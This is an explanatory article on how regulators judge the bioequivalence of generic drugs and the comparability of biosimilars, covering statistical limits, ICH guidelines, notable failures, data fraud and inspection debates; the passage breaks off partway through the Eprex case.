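The limits of 80 to 125 percent apply to blood levels of the drug, not to the contents of the tablet, which must have the same labeled strength as the original. The whole confidence interval must fall within these limits, so the average has to be a good deal closer to 100 than the limits themselves. Andrade wrote his article because many people, including some doctors, wrongly believe that a generic may contain anything from 80 to 125 percent of the stated dose.

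How much closer depends on the size of the study, which defenders of generics sometimes overlook. Suppose the company that got 0.88 repeats the study with 48 people and gets 0.88 again. The interval is now 82.2 to 94.2 percent, and the generic passes. The data show quite clearly that it delivers less drug than the original, but also that the shortfall is within what FDA accepts. A company could therefore get a 12 percent difference approved by running a larger study, though in practice generics have usually come much closer.

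A company could also repeat a study until it passed by chance. A generic whose true average is exactly at the limit has up to a 5 percent chance of passing each time, and up to about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. ICH therefore requires applicants to list all relevant bioequivalence studies, including failed ones, and to supply at least a summary of each.

One example is mifepristone, a drug that doctors use to end early pregnancies. *Pharmacokinetics and bioequivalence of two formulations of mifepristone tablets* reports a crossover study in 40 healthy Chinese volunteers. The ratio for AUC was 104.3 percent, with an interval of 95.3 to 114.1. The ratio for Cmax was closer to 100 percent, at 98.8, but its interval was wider, at 87.4 to 111.6, because Cmax varied more within each person (33 percent, against 24 for AUC). Cmax often varies more because it depends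 on a single moment when the blood level is changing fast.

All of these figures are averages, so a generic could in principle match the original in most people and behave quite differently in a few, who would appear in the data as outliers. FDA's 1992 guidance gives this as a reason not to delete outliers. An odd result may come from a faulty tablet or from the one volunteer who represents a small group of patients for whom the products aren't equivalent, and a study of 24 people usually can't show which.

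### Wider limits for highly variable drugs

The ordinary test is very hard to pass when a drug's blood levels vary a lot from one dose to the next. With 24 volunteers and within-subject variation of 40 percent, the observed ratio would have to be between 0.968 and 1.033. At 50 percent, even a ratio of exactly 1.00 would fail, because its interval would run from 79.1 to 126.4 percent, so the original drug could fail when tested against itself.

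One solution is to recruit more people. If a generic truly delivers 95 percent of the original's exposure, a study needs about 20 volunteers to have an 80 percent chance of passing when the variation is 20 percent, and about 66 when it is 40 percent. But this exposes more healthy people to a drug to detect a difference that may not matter much. Patients on the original already experience large swings in exposure between doses. If the drug is safe and effective despite those swings, a modest shift in the average is unlikely to harm them.

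FDA and European regulators therefore let the limits widen with the variability of the reference product, once its within-subject variation reaches about 30 percent. The company must measure that variability by giving the reference product to the same people at least twice, which takes three or four periods instead of two. Let *μ*T and *μ*R be the true average logarithms for the test and reference products, and *σ*WR the within-subject standard deviation of the reference. FDA's condition is

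(*μ*T − *μ*R)² / *σ*WR² ≤ (ln 1.25 / 0.25)²

Taking square roots shows that the ratio of the averages can lie between *e*^(−0.893*σ*WR) and *e*^(0.893*σ*WR). The company must show with 95 percent confidence that its product meets the condition. The observed ratio must also be between 80 and 125 percent, so that a product with a badly mismatched average can't pass because of high variability.

The European formula uses 0.760 instead of 0.893 and stops widening the limits when variation reaches 50 percent. It applies only to Cmax, and only if the company can justify why a larger difference wouldn't matter clinically. AUC still has to meet the usual limits.

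| Within-subject variation of the reference | Limits implied by FDA's formula (AUC and Cmax) | European limits (Cmax only) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76.9 to 130.0% | 80.0 to 125.0% |
| 40% | 70.9 to 141.0% | 74.6 to 134.0% |
| 50% | 65.6 to 152.5% | 69.8 to 143.2% |
| 60% | 61.0 to 164.0% | 69.8 to 143.2% |

The European limits widen smoothly from 80 and 125 percent, but FDA's jump as soon as a drug qualifies. A drug whose true variation is just under 30 percent may get the wider limits if a small study overestimates that variation. For drugs near the threshold, the risk of passing a poor copy then rises above the intended 5 percent.

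### Tighter limits for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index

The usual limits may be too loose for a few drugs that have a narrow therapeutic index, meaning a small gap between a dose that works and one that harms. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but slightly too much can cause serious bleeding and slightly too little can leave the patient unprotected. Tacrolimus, which stops the body from rejecting a transplanted organ, poses a similar problem.

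European regulators use fixed limits of 90.00 to 111.11 percent for the AUC of such drugs, and for Cmax as well if the peak is particularly important. The generic in the worked example, with an interval of 86.1 to 104.8 percent, would fail.

FDA instead scales the limits to the reference product's variability, in a method it first proposed for warfarin in 2012. The formula has the same form as before, with smaller constants:

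(*μ*T − *μ*R)² / *σ*WR² ≤ (ln(1/0.9) / 0.10)²

This gives limits of *e*^(±1.054*σ*WR). If the reference has a within-subject standard deviation of 0.10, or about 10 percent, the limits are 90.0 to 111.1 percent, the same as in Europe. At 0.05, they tighten to 94.9 to 105.4 percent. The reasoning is that if the original produces very steady blood levels, patients and doctors have come to depend on them. The generic must also pass the ordinary 80 to 125 percent test, so the limits are never wider than usual.

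FDA also compares how consistent the two products are, which the ordinary test does not do. Each volunteer takes each product twice. The ratio of the generic's within-subject standard deviation to the reference's must have a 90 percent confidence interval with an upper limit of 2.5 or less. Without this condition, a generic warfarin could match the reference's average while delivering too much on some days and too little on others.

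The two approaches can give different limits. If the reference drug's levels vary by 20 percent within a person, FDA's formula gives limits of 81.2 to 123.2 percent, hardly tighter than normal, while the European limits stay at 90.00 to 111.11 percent. FDA's approach works as intended only if drugs with a narrow therapeutic index have low within-subject variation. Most do, because a drug that is dangerous at slightly the wrong level would be hard to use if its levels varied much within a patient.

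### When a dissolution test is enough

Some generics need no study in people. If a tablet dissolves completely within minutes, the drug reaches the intestine much as it would if the patient had swallowed a solution. Absorption then depends on how fast the stomach empties, and the tablet's design makes little difference.

ICH's M9 guideline waives human studies for some drugs based on this argument. The drug must be highly soluble, meaning the largest single dose dissolves in 250 ml of liquid across the range of acidity in the gut. If the body also absorbs at least 85 percent of the drug, the company usually only needs to show that both products dissolve quickly and similarly. If the body absorbs less, both products must release at least 85 percent of the drug within 15 minutes, and their inactive ingredients must be nearly the same, since an ingredient that speeds up the gut could reduce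 absorption. Drugs with a narrow therapeutic index don't qualify.

Waivers are also common for additional strengths of the same generic, so a company that sells 5, 10 and 20 mg tablets may not need to test all three in people. ICH's *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2026), known as M13B, sets out the conditions. The strengths should contain the same ingredients in the same proportions and be made by the same kind of process. The company then dissolves at least 12 tablets of each strength at three levels of acidity, ranging from an empty stomach's to the intestine's, and in the liquid it uses for routine quality control.

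If both strengths release at least 85 percent of the drug within 15 minutes, ICH accepts them as similar without further calculation. Otherwise the company normally calculates a similarity factor called *f*2:

*f*2 = 50 × log₁₀(100 / √(1 + *M*))

*M* is the average squared difference, in percentage points, between the amounts dissolved at each sampling time. Identical curves have an *f*2 of 100, and the pass mark is 50, which means a typical difference of about 10 points. If two strengths differ by 8, 8 and 4 points at three sampling times, *M* is 48 and *f*2 is 57.7, so they pass.

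When the results vary too much from tablet to tablet, a single value of *f*2 is unreliable, so the company resamples its data many times to get an interval for *f*2. The median must still be at least 50, and the lower end of the 90 percent interval must be at least 46. FDA had been using 50 for the lower end as well. *Navigating the Draft ICH M13B Additional Strengths Biowaiver Guideline* (Zhang, Tampal and Raines, 2025) reports that this was so strict that a product's results sometimes failed when FDA compared them with each other.

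The requirement for matching proportions should cause the industry few problems. FDA staff reviewed more than 700 approved applications that had used this kind of waiver, and in over 80 percent of them the strengths were already in direct proportion.

### What regulators have agreed on so far

Before M13A, a company that wanted to sell the same generic in several countries had to follow different rules in each. ICH adopted M13A in July 2024. It took effect in the European Union on January 25, 2025, replacing the corresponding parts of the European Medicines Agency's older guideline, *Investigation of bioequivalence*. FDA began applying it in October 2024 and had revised more than 800 of its guidances on individual drugs by September 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues.

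The main change in the United States was to the number of studies FDA recommends for certain oral products. Hogan Lovells' *FDA now recommends only one study to show bioequivalence* reports that FDA had long recommended two and now recommends one. Companies had usually run one study with food and one without.

ICH adopted M13B on August 4, 2026, and national regulators now have to put it into effect. The third guideline, M13C, will cover highly variable drugs, drugs with a narrow therapeutic index and more complicated study designs. Zhang and colleagues expected a draft in June 2027. Until ICH finishes M13C, the American and European formulas for these drugs will probably remain different.

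M13A also leaves a gap for drugs that need to work quickly, such as some painkillers. Two tablets can have the same AUC and Cmax even if one takes noticeably longer to start working. ICH lets companies compare the time to peak concentration, or the AUC over the first part of the curve. But *Comparison of Metrics for Investigating Bioequivalence in Onset of Action* points out that M13A doesn't explain how to judge the results.

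### Drugs that act where they are applied

For eye drops and asthma inhalers, as for skin creams, blood levels are a poor measure of how much drug reaches the place where it acts. Patients swallow part of each inhaled dose, for instance, so the drug in the blood may have come from the gut as well as the lungs. Two inhalers could therefore give the same AUC while delivering different amounts to the airways.

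For a drug that isn't meant to enter the bloodstream, the law lets FDA accept another scientifically valid method of measuring bioequivalence if the agency expects the method to detect a significant difference in safety or effect. Finding such a method has often been difficult.

The most direct method is a trial in patients. The company randomly assigns them to the generic, the original or a placebo, and both active products must beat the placebo. For a result such as "cured" or "not cured", the 90 percent interval for the difference in success rates between generic and original must lie between -20 and +20 percentage points. These trials are expensive and not very sensitive. If each group has 200 patients and the original cures 60 percent of them, a generic that cures 49 percent could still pass. The dose may also be higher than some patients need, so a cream that delivers too little drug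 could still match the original's results.

Steroid creams offer a better measure because they narrow the small blood vessels and turn the skin pale. Since the 1990s, FDA has accepted studies that compare how pale two creams make the skin of healthy volunteers. The company first has to find how long to leave the cream on. If it stays on too long, the skin becomes as pale as it can get, and a weak cream looks the same as a strong one.

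For some other creams, FDA now accepts laboratory evidence alone. The generic must have the same ingredients in nearly the same amounts, and the same physical structure and properties, such as thickness, acidity and the size of any drug particles. The company also measures how fast the drug leaves the cream and, in many cases, how fast it passes through samples of human skin. FDA set out such an approach in 2016 for acyclovir cream, a cold sore treatment.

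Vancomycin capsules raised the same issue because they treat a bacterial infection of the bowel, and very little of the drug enters the blood. FDA decided that a dissolution test could be enough if the generic had the same inactive ingredients as the original in nearly the same amounts. ViroPharma, which sold the original, argued that only a trial in patients could show equivalence, but FDA approved the first generics in April 2012.

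Inhalers are harder still because the dose that reaches the lungs depends on the drug, the device, and how the patient breathes. No single test covers all of this, so FDA combines several for many inhalers. For copies of Advair Diskus, an asthma inhaler with two active ingredients, it asked for laboratory measurements of the dose and particle size, a blood-level study, a trial in patients with asthma, and a device that patients could use in the same way. FDA approved the first generic version of Advair Diskus in January 2019, more than 18 years after the original.

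## How well generics match the originals, and where the method has failed

A generic can pass the usual test with an average exposure about 10 percent above or below the original's, but most come much closer. *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 2,070 single-dose studies of generic tablets and capsules that FDA approved between 1996 and 2007. On average, the generic's AUC was 3.2 percent above or below the original's, and its Cmax was 4.6 percent above or below. (The abstract gives 3.56 and 4.35 percent, but the figures in the main text fit the subgroup results better.) The AUC differed by less than 10 percent in 97.6 percent of the studies, and never by more than 16 percent.

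Some of this difference is due to chance. In the worked example with 24 volunteers, a study that compared the original with itself would show a difference of about 4.6 percent on average. A typical generic may therefore be closer to the original than its study suggests.

The review, which FDA staff helped write, covered only studies that had passed, and a generic that passed partly by luck looks closer to the original than it is. Companies did not have to send FDA all their failed studies until July 2009, so nobody knows how many studies failed in addition to the 2,070 that passed. Products that release their drug slowly or after a delay matched slightly less well than ordinary tablets and capsules. Their Cmax was within 10 percent of the original's in 87.5 percent of studies, compared with 92.3 percent for the ordinary products.

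Patients also switch between generics that no one has compared directly. *Investigation into the interchangeability of generic formulations using immunosuppressants* estimates how much such generics differ, using studies that compared each one with the original. More than 80 percent of the generics also met the usual limits against each other. For the rest, the data did not establish either equivalence or a definite difference. Indirect comparisons have wide margins of error, so some of these pairs would probably have passed a direct test.

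### Results in patients

If matching blood levels produce matching effects, patients should do equally well on the generic or the original. Most trials that check this are small.

*Clinical Equivalence of Generic and Brand-Name Drugs Used in Cardiovascular Disease* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known review. It covers 47 articles, 38 of which reported randomized trials. Generic and brand-name drugs gave equivalent results in all seven trials of beta-blockers and all five of warfarin, but in only five of the seven trials of calcium channel blockers. Pooling the trials with suitable data, which covered 837 people, gave a difference of −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.08. The whole interval lies within 0.2 of zero, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect, so the review is good evidence against even a small average difference in what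 the trials measured.

The studies mostly measured outcomes such as blood pressure and clotting, not heart attacks or deaths. *Pharmacotherapy for Essential Hypertension* adds that many studies in such reviews were small and short, and mostly enrolled young, healthy people. Manzoli and colleagues (2016), in *Generic versus brand-name drugs used in cardiovascular diseases*, also concluded from 74 randomized trials that generics match brand-name drugs, but conceded that very few of the trials both looked at serious outcomes and followed patients for more than three months. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) carried out a new analysis in *Can Generic Medications Be a Safe and Effective Alternative to Brand-Name Drugs*, and said that earlier analyses had not provided enough evidence.

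Insurance records cover far more people, but those patients or their insurers choose the medicines. People who pay extra for a brand may be richer, or may have done badly on a generic before. A patient who distrusts generics may also feel worse after switching to one, even if the new tablet is identical. Doctors call this a nocebo effect.

*Comparative Effectiveness of Generic and Brand-Name Medication Use* (Desai et al., 2019) reduced this problem by using "authorized generics", which are original drugs that some originators sell without the brand name. Patients who take them think of them as generics. The study compared authorized generics with independent generics of eight medicines, in about 2.26 million matched pairs of patients. Most comparisons showed similar rates of outcomes such as heart disease and fractures. For two antidepressants, patients on generics went into psychiatric hospitals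 slightly more often than patients on the brand, but so did patients on the authorized generics. Because an authorized generic is the same drug as the brand, that second difference must come from the patients or their expectations.

This is the strongest large study of generics, though matching can only adjust for what the records contain. A less reassuring study, by Leclerc and colleagues (2017), followed 136,177 older people in Quebec as generics of three blood pressure drugs came onto the market. Hospital and emergency visits among generic users rose by 8 to 14 percent in the first month. The researchers could not rule out that people who switched differed from those who didn't, and they had no authorized generic for comparison. Still, nobody has shown that the increase was only an artifact.

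### Generic drugs for epilepsy

Doctors have worried most about epilepsy, because a single seizure can lead to serious injury or the loss of a driving license. *Potential problems and recommendations regarding substitution of generic antiepileptic drugs*, a 2016 review, cites guidelines that advise patients whose seizures are well controlled not to switch between products. *Nocebo in Biosimilars and Generics in Neurology* describes a Canadian study that found more hospital admissions among patients who took several generics of the epilepsy drug topiramate than among those who took the brand. However, patients with unstable epilepsy may have changed products more often, which could explain the difference.

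The EQUIGEN trials avoided this problem by assigning the products at random. The researchers chose two generics of lamotrigine, another epilepsy drug, because they seemed likely to differ. In the first trial, Privitera and colleagues (2016) gave both generics to 35 patients who already took lamotrigine every day. The patients switched between them every two weeks for eight weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which product they had. Among the 33 who finished, the 90 percent interval for the ratio of one generic to the other was 98 to 103 percent for AUC and 99 to 105 percent for Cmax. In the second trial, Berg and colleagues (2017) gave 50 patients single doses of the brand and both generics, and all three were bioequivalent.

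The trials answer the objection that tests in healthy volunteers might miss a difference that matters in patients with epilepsy. They also show that two generics can match each other closely. But they are far too small to show whether switching causes seizures. Even if none of 33 patients has an extra seizure, the true risk could still be as high as about 9 percent.

Weaker studies continue to appear. In 2025, *Efficacy and safety of branded vs generic lacosamide in epilepsy* compared 30 patients on branded lacosamide with 30 on a generic. The average daily dose was 275 mg in the branded group and 168 mg in the generic group, so the results are weak evidence of whether the tablets were equivalent.

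### Bupropion: the strength nobody tested

Wellbutrin XL is an extended-release form of the antidepressant bupropion. FDA approved five generics of its 300 mg tablet, but the makers had run their bioequivalence studies on the 150 mg tablet. FDA's guidance at the time allowed this, and RAPS reports that the agency feared 300 mg could cause seizures in healthy volunteers. FDA assumed that if the smaller tablets matched, the larger ones would too.

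Impax made one of these generics and Teva sold it as Budeprion XL. Soon after its approval in December 2006, patients who had switched to it began to report that their depression was coming back. Citeline's *Teva’s generic Wellbutrin XL equivalence validated* puts the number of reports at 85 in the first half of 2007. That year ConsumerLab, an independent testing company, found that the generic released 34 percent of its drug in the first two hours, compared with 8 percent for Wellbutrin. FDA reviewed the evidence and reaffirmed in April 2008 that the products were equivalent.

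FDA also asked the companies to test the 300 mg tablet in patients who had complained. They began a study but abandoned it in late 2011 because they couldn't recruit enough of these patients. By then FDA was already sponsoring its own routine study of the 300 mg tablet in 24 healthy adults, no more than the usual number. The results came in August 2012 and showed that Budeprion's average peak was only about 75 percent of Wellbutrin's and its total exposure about 86 percent, a problem FDA had missed for nearly six years.

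FDA changed Budeprion's code from AB to BX, and the companies stopped selling it. Pink Sheet's *Generic Bupropion XL Must Be Retested* (2012) describes this as apparently the first downgrade based on patients' complaints. FDA then asked the other four companies to test their 300 mg tablets. According to FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies* update on bupropion (2013), three products passed, but Watson's failed and the company withdrew it. Pink Sheet's *Watson’s Bupropion XL Undone By Outlier Patient, Bankrupt CRO* (2013) attributes that failure to one outlying volunteer and the bankruptcy of the company that ran the study. In total, two of the five approved products lost their rating after testing at 300 mg, the strength patients were taking.

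The failure here came from assuming that equivalence at one strength meant equivalence at another, not from the equivalence test itself. That assumption is much safer for an ordinary tablet than for an extended-release one, whose coating controls how fast the drug comes out. FDA now recommends testing the 300 mg tablet directly. In 2010, *Bioequivalence* reported that searches had found essentially no product that was bioequivalent but failed in patients, and Budeprion isn't a clear exception because it was never bioequivalent at 300 mg.

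Janet Woodcock, who ran FDA's drug center, also admitted with two colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency's approach "did not provide the right conclusion regarding therapeutic equivalence in a timely manner", according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Generics Research Forges Ahead After Agency’s Bupropion Mea Culpa*. RAPS reports that FDA had approved another generic bupropion in July 2010, when it already knew of the concerns.

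The generics that stayed on the market have since passed a more demanding test. In *Bioequivalence and Therapeutic Equivalence of Generic and Brand Bupropion*, Kharasch, Neiner and colleagues (2019) gave the brand and three generics to people with major depression, who took each in turn without knowing which it was. The 67 who finished had equivalent blood levels on all four products.

### Concerta: the right amount at the wrong time

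Concerta is a once-a-day form of methylphenidate, a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Its outer coating releases some of the drug immediately. The core then pumps out the rest at a rising rate so that a child who takes a tablet at breakfast doesn't need another at school.

Two generics, from Mallinckrodt and Kremers Urban, met the usual limits for AUC and Cmax. Patients and parents then complained that the effect wore off too early. FDA reanalyzed the companies' data and ran its own laboratory tests. In November 2014 it announced that, in some people, the generics might deliver the drug more slowly between 7 and 12 hours after the dose. Total exposure over the day (AUC) and peak concentration (Cmax) would not necessarily show that a child had too little of the drug in the afternoon.

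FDA moved both products from AB to BX and revised its recommendations to have companies compare exposure over separate parts of the day as well as in total. Measurement had failed in a different way than it had with bupropion, because the companies tested the right tablets but did not measure the property that made Concerta useful. The evidence was also weaker than in the bupropion case, because FDA said only that the data no longer established equivalence. Nearly two years later, FDA began formal proceedings to withdraw the approvals, and Pink Sheet reported that both companies seemed ready to contest the withdrawals.

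FDA also downgraded a generic of tacrolimus, the transplant drug with a narrow therapeutic index. After the agency tightened its testing recommendations, new studies suggested that Accord's version might produce higher concentrations than the original, according to Pink Sheet. FDA found no problem with five other generics.

### Heparin and valsartan: what the tests did not look for

Heparin, which prevents blood clots, comes from the intestines of pigs. In late 2007 and early 2008, American patients injected with it began to have severe allergic reactions and sudden drops in blood pressure. A children's hospital in Missouri noticed a cluster among its dialysis patients and alerted public health officials, who traced most of the cases to heparin sold by Baxter. FDA eventually counted 81 reports of deaths involving these symptoms, though many of the patients were already very ill and the reports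 could not prove the cause of death.

Someone in the Chinese supply chain had added oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheap chemical made from animal cartilage, to heparin. The standard test measured how well a sample slowed clotting, and the adulterant slowed clotting too, so contaminated batches passed. Researchers identified the adulterant with nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals a molecule's structure. FDA had also never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied Baxter, because its staff had confused the plant with another that had a similar name.

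The argument for approving a copy depends on the active ingredient being the same. In the heparin case, the test for sameness did not distinguish heparin from the adulterant, so regulators added tests that do. FDA also opened an office in China in 2008. The contamination could have affected an original as easily as a generic, because it entered with the raw material.

In June 2018, the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai told regulators that its valsartan, a blood pressure drug, contained NDMA, a nitrosamine that probably causes cancer in people. The company had changed its chemical process several years earlier, and the new reaction produced NDMA as a by-product. Routine purity tests did not cover NDMA because no one had expected it to form.

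A bioequivalence study would not have detected the NDMA, because these tablets delivered the right amount of valsartan. FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from the affected batches every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer. Roughly a third of those people would develop cancer anyway, so neither doctors' reports nor an ordinary trial could have revealed the risk, and only a chemist looking for the impurity could have found it.

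Companies recalled the affected tablets in many countries. FDA published test methods and limits, and in 2020 it told manufacturers to review how nitrosamines might form in their products. Some originals had the problem too, including the smoking-cessation drug Chantix, which Pfizer recalled in 2021.

### When the data are false

Everything so far assumes that the measurements are genuine. In the late 1980s, investigators found that some generic makers had cheated. Vitarine, for instance, had put the original drug, Dyazide, into its own capsules for the bioequivalence study, so the study compared Dyazide with itself. FDA employees had also taken bribes from generic companies. FDA responded by requiring laboratories to keep samples of the products used in these studies, so that inspectors could check what the volunteers had swallowed. In 1992 Congress gave FDA the power to bar people and companies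 convicted of such crimes from the generic drug business.

Ranbaxy, an Indian company that was once among the largest suppliers of generics to the United States, falsified data on a much larger scale. While working there, Dinesh Thakur discovered that the company had invented test results in its applications to regulators, and he took his evidence to FDA in 2005. FDA blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs in 2008 and stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from one of its plants in 2009. In 2013 the company pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including false statements about tests of whether its drugs stayed stable in storage, and agreed to pay $500 million. By then Congress had introduced fees on generic makers, partly to fund more foreign inspections, and had told FDA to choose which plants to inspect based on risk, regardless of location.

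Many generic companies pay contract laboratories to run their studies, so one bad laboratory can undermine dozens of approvals. In 2016 FDA told companies to repeat studies by Semler Research in Bangalore, because inspectors had found evidence that the laboratory swapped and manipulated volunteers' blood samples. Spanish inspectors later found serious irregularities at Synapse Labs in Pune. In 2024 the European Medicines Agency confirmed its recommendation to suspend several hundred generics that relied on Synapse's studies and lacked adequate evidence from elsewhere. FDA told American applicants to repeat the Synapse studies and changed the ratings of approved products to BX.

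Some of the generics with false studies probably still match their originals, and new studies could show it. But without genuine data nobody knows which ones do, and patients can't tell from taking them.

The problem persists. In the first half of 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to a foreign testing laboratory that had systematically destroyed records and backdated documents, according to National Law Review's *At the Half* (2026). Pink Sheet's *GDUFA IV* reports that FDA also wants more time to review generic applications when it finds problems with the data.

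### What happens after approval

After FDA approves a generic, the company makes thousands of batches, but the volunteers in the bioequivalence study took tablets from only one batch. The manufacturer must test every later batch against approved specifications and may sell only those that pass. It must also keep reserve samples, which can be tested if a problem emerges. When FDA found in 2025 that Integrity Partners Group had not tested its over-the-counter products properly, it demanded a plan to test reserve samples from every batch still within its expiry date (FDA, *Integrity Partners Group*, 2025).

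Reports from patients and doctors exposed the contaminated heparin within months because the reactions were sudden and dramatic. Reports about bupropion identified the right product, but FDA could dismiss them because depression often returns without any change of tablet. Reports didn't help with valsartan. They also can't show that a company invented its data, which an inspector or an insider usually has to uncover.

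FDA can downgrade a generic's code quickly, and pharmacists then generally stop substituting it for the brand. Doctors may still prescribe it because the approval remains in force. To withdraw approval without the company's consent, FDA must give notice and offer a hearing, which can take years. FDA avoided this with both failed bupropion generics because their makers agreed to withdraw. The formal withdrawals came in March 2013 (RAPS, *FDA Withdraws Approval for Impax's Budeprion after Bioequivalence Concerns Raised*, 2013) and April 2014 (Gaffney, *FDA Formally Withdraws Approval for Second Generic Version of Popular Antidepressant*, 2014), months after sales had stopped.

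### The dispute over foreign factories

Critics argue that these safeguards are weakest where companies make most of America's generics. India supplies about 40 percent of them, according to News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers*. The FDA has usually given foreign plants weeks of notice before inspections, while it inspects American plants mostly without warning.

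Kwiecinski, who runs a company that sells regulatory information, and Yuan compared FDA inspections with drug imports between 2014 and 2024. Their press release, *FDA Foreign Inspection Gap Grows as U.S. Drug Imports Surge* (EIN Presswire), reports that inspections in China fell from 101.8 to 18.3 for every billion dollars of drugs imported from there. Inspectors found objectionable conditions in 61.9 percent of foreign inspections and 49.3 percent of American ones. The ratio of inspections to imports exaggerates the decline, since it also falls when imports grow or become more expensive. The higher rate of objectionable conditions abroad is more worrying, although the FDA chooses plants partly by risk and an objectionable condition doesn't necessarily mean a bad drug.

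The critics' most direct evidence about patients comes from *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh, Gray and colleagues, 2025), which matched generics made in India with American-made versions of the same drugs. The Indian products had 54 percent more reports of serious adverse events, such as hospital admissions and deaths. Older generics accounted for most of the gap, possibly because companies are cutting costs on drugs that no longer make much money. But anyone can file such a report, and the patients who took the two sets of products may have differed, so the 54 percent does not measure how much more dangerous the Indian drugs were.

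ProPublica also found that FDA had done little testing of its own. In fiscal 2025 the agency tested 46 drugs, and for 29 of them it tested only one manufacturer's product. All but one of the 46 passed every test. FDA has long cited results like these as evidence that the drug supply is sound. Yet even in a random sample, one failure in 46 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 10 percent. FDA says it has deliberately tested riskier products since 2018, which would make the result more reassuring, but ProPublica found that it had often failed to test drugs from factories with the worst records.

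FDA answers that every manufacturer must meet the same standards, wherever it operates and whether it makes brands or generics. In FDA's *Ensuring Quality and Access* (2026), two of its directors wrote that anecdotes about bad generics can leave out important context, including FDA's inspections and monitoring on top of companies' own tests. The agency has also argued that more enforcement doesn't mean drug quality has fallen. When it sent nearly five times as many warning letters to drug makers in fiscal 2018 as in 2015, it attributed the increase to better targeting of problem plants.

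FDA made 87 percent of its Indian inspections without notice in the latest year, up from 47 percent the year before, according to News India Times. Even the generic industry's trade association supports more unannounced visits abroad. Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of Indian drug plant inspections with the most serious classification fell from 20 in 2024 to 11 in 2025. But total inspections also fell, from 284 to 212. At the 2024 rate, 212 inspections would have produced about 15 such findings, so the drop in inspections accounts for more than half of the decline in serious findings.

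In November 2026 FDA announced that it would buy more drugs from pharmacies and wholesalers and test them itself. The trade association had already objected to broad, untargeted testing, arguing that tests outside the approved methods could give misleading results (AAM, 2026). That is a fair objection to careless testing, but targeted testing alone can't show how common bad generics are, because it leaves out the drugs nobody suspects. FDA has not said how many drugs it will test or how it will choose them, and the pharmacists who will sell it the samples are still asking for details (NCPA, *Unanswered questions on FDA sampling program*, 2026).

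## How biosimilars are compared with their reference products

A biologic is a mixture that another company can't reproduce exactly, so a biosimilar maker has to show that its own mixture is close enough to the original and that the remaining differences don't matter to patients.

### Why proteins vary

The gene for an antibody such as trastuzumab determines the order of its amino acids, the units that make up a protein, and a second company can copy that order exactly. Further changes to the protein depend on the company's cell line, a population of cells all descended from one cell, and on conditions in the tank where the cells grow.

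An antibody consists of four protein chains that must fold into the right shape and join together. A badly folded molecule may not bind its target and is more likely to clump with others. The attached sugars vary because the cells don't finish every sugar chain in the same way. Temperature, acidity, nutrients and the day of harvest affect the result.

Some of these differences can affect how well a drug works or how safe it is. Most antibody molecules carry a sugar called fucose, and the few without it bind more tightly to a receptor on certain immune cells. Trastuzumab works partly by marking cancer cells for those immune cells to kill, so a small change in the share of molecules without fucose can change how well it does this. The species of the cells used to make the antibody also matters, because mouse cells can add a sugar called alpha-gal, which human cells don't make. Cetuximab, a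 cancer antibody made in mouse cells, has caused severe allergic reactions in patients who already had antibodies against alpha-gal.

The protein keeps changing after the cells release it, as oxygen and water alter some of its amino acids. Purification leaves traces of the cells' own proteins and some clumps of the drug, and either can provoke an immune reaction.

### Comparing a biologic with its own earlier version

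Companies that make original biologics faced this problem before anyone tried to copy their products. Moving to a bigger tank, a second factory or a new stock of cells can alter the mixture. Repeating the clinical trials each time would be impractical, so regulators have since the 1990s accepted laboratory comparisons for many changes, including major ones.

ICH set out the method in its 2004 guideline Q5E. It defines comparability as a conclusion that the product's quality attributes are highly similar before and after a manufacturing change, with no harm to safety or efficacy. The two versions need not be identical. But similar measurements aren't sufficient by themselves, because the company must also know enough about the product to predict that any difference won't affect patients.

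The same method applies when a company changes how it makes an approved biosimilar. FDA published its final guidance on these changes, *Postapproval Manufacturing Changes to Biosimilar and Interchangeable Biosimilar Products* (2026), in October 2026. The company compares batches from before and after the change side by side, and it needs more evidence when the risk is greater. It may also store both versions under harsh conditions, such as heat, because differences in how they break down can reveal a change that ordinary tests miss. FDA must approve a major change before the company sells the new version. For a moderate change, the company usually has to notify FDA at least 30 days before distribution, and it can list minor changes in an annual report.

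FDA previously applied this advice only to ordinary biosimilars. According to Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Q&A Guidance On Postapproval Manufacturing Changes* (2026), it now also applies the advice to biosimilars that pharmacists may substitute for the original, which it had excluded because it had little experience with them.

A biosimilar maker that changes its product doesn't normally have to compare it with the reference product again. If the old and new versions differ too much, the maker can use the reference data in its original application to help justify the difference. Differences could therefore accumulate over successive changes, which FDA avoids with generics by using a common reference. FDA limits this risk by asking for past results to include the batches the company used in its original comparison and clinical studies. But this compares the biosimilar only with its own earlier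 batches, and the reference product may meanwhile be changing in a different direction.

Regulators built the biosimilar route on the same reasoning. The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on a tailored clinical approach in biosimilar development* (2026) argues that replacing the stock of cells used to make a biologic, or even the type of cell, is scientifically comparable to developing a biosimilar. If regulators accept such a change without a new efficacy trial, requiring one for every biosimilar would be inconsistent.

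The comparison is fair for the finished product, but an original maker knows more. It has years of records on how its process affects the protein, and it can test the material at every stage. A biosimilar maker has only the finished vials it can buy, so it must learn about the original by measuring them. (An AI developer that updates its own model has a similar advantage over an outsider who tries to imitate it.)

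### Eprex and the limits of laboratory comparison

Even a drug's original maker can miss something when it changes the formulation. Eprex is a version of erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates bone marrow to make red blood cells. Johnson & Johnson sold it outside the United States for anemia in kidney patients. It contained albumin from human blood as a stabilizer. In 1998, European regulators wanted the albumin removed because they feared it might transmit the human form of mad cow disease, and the company replaced it with polysorbate 80, a common detergent-like ingredient.

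Some patients then developed pure red cell aplasia, in which the marrow almost stops making red cells. Their immune systems had produced antibodies against the drug, and the antibodies also blocked the patients' own erythropoietin. Many came to depend on blood transfusions.

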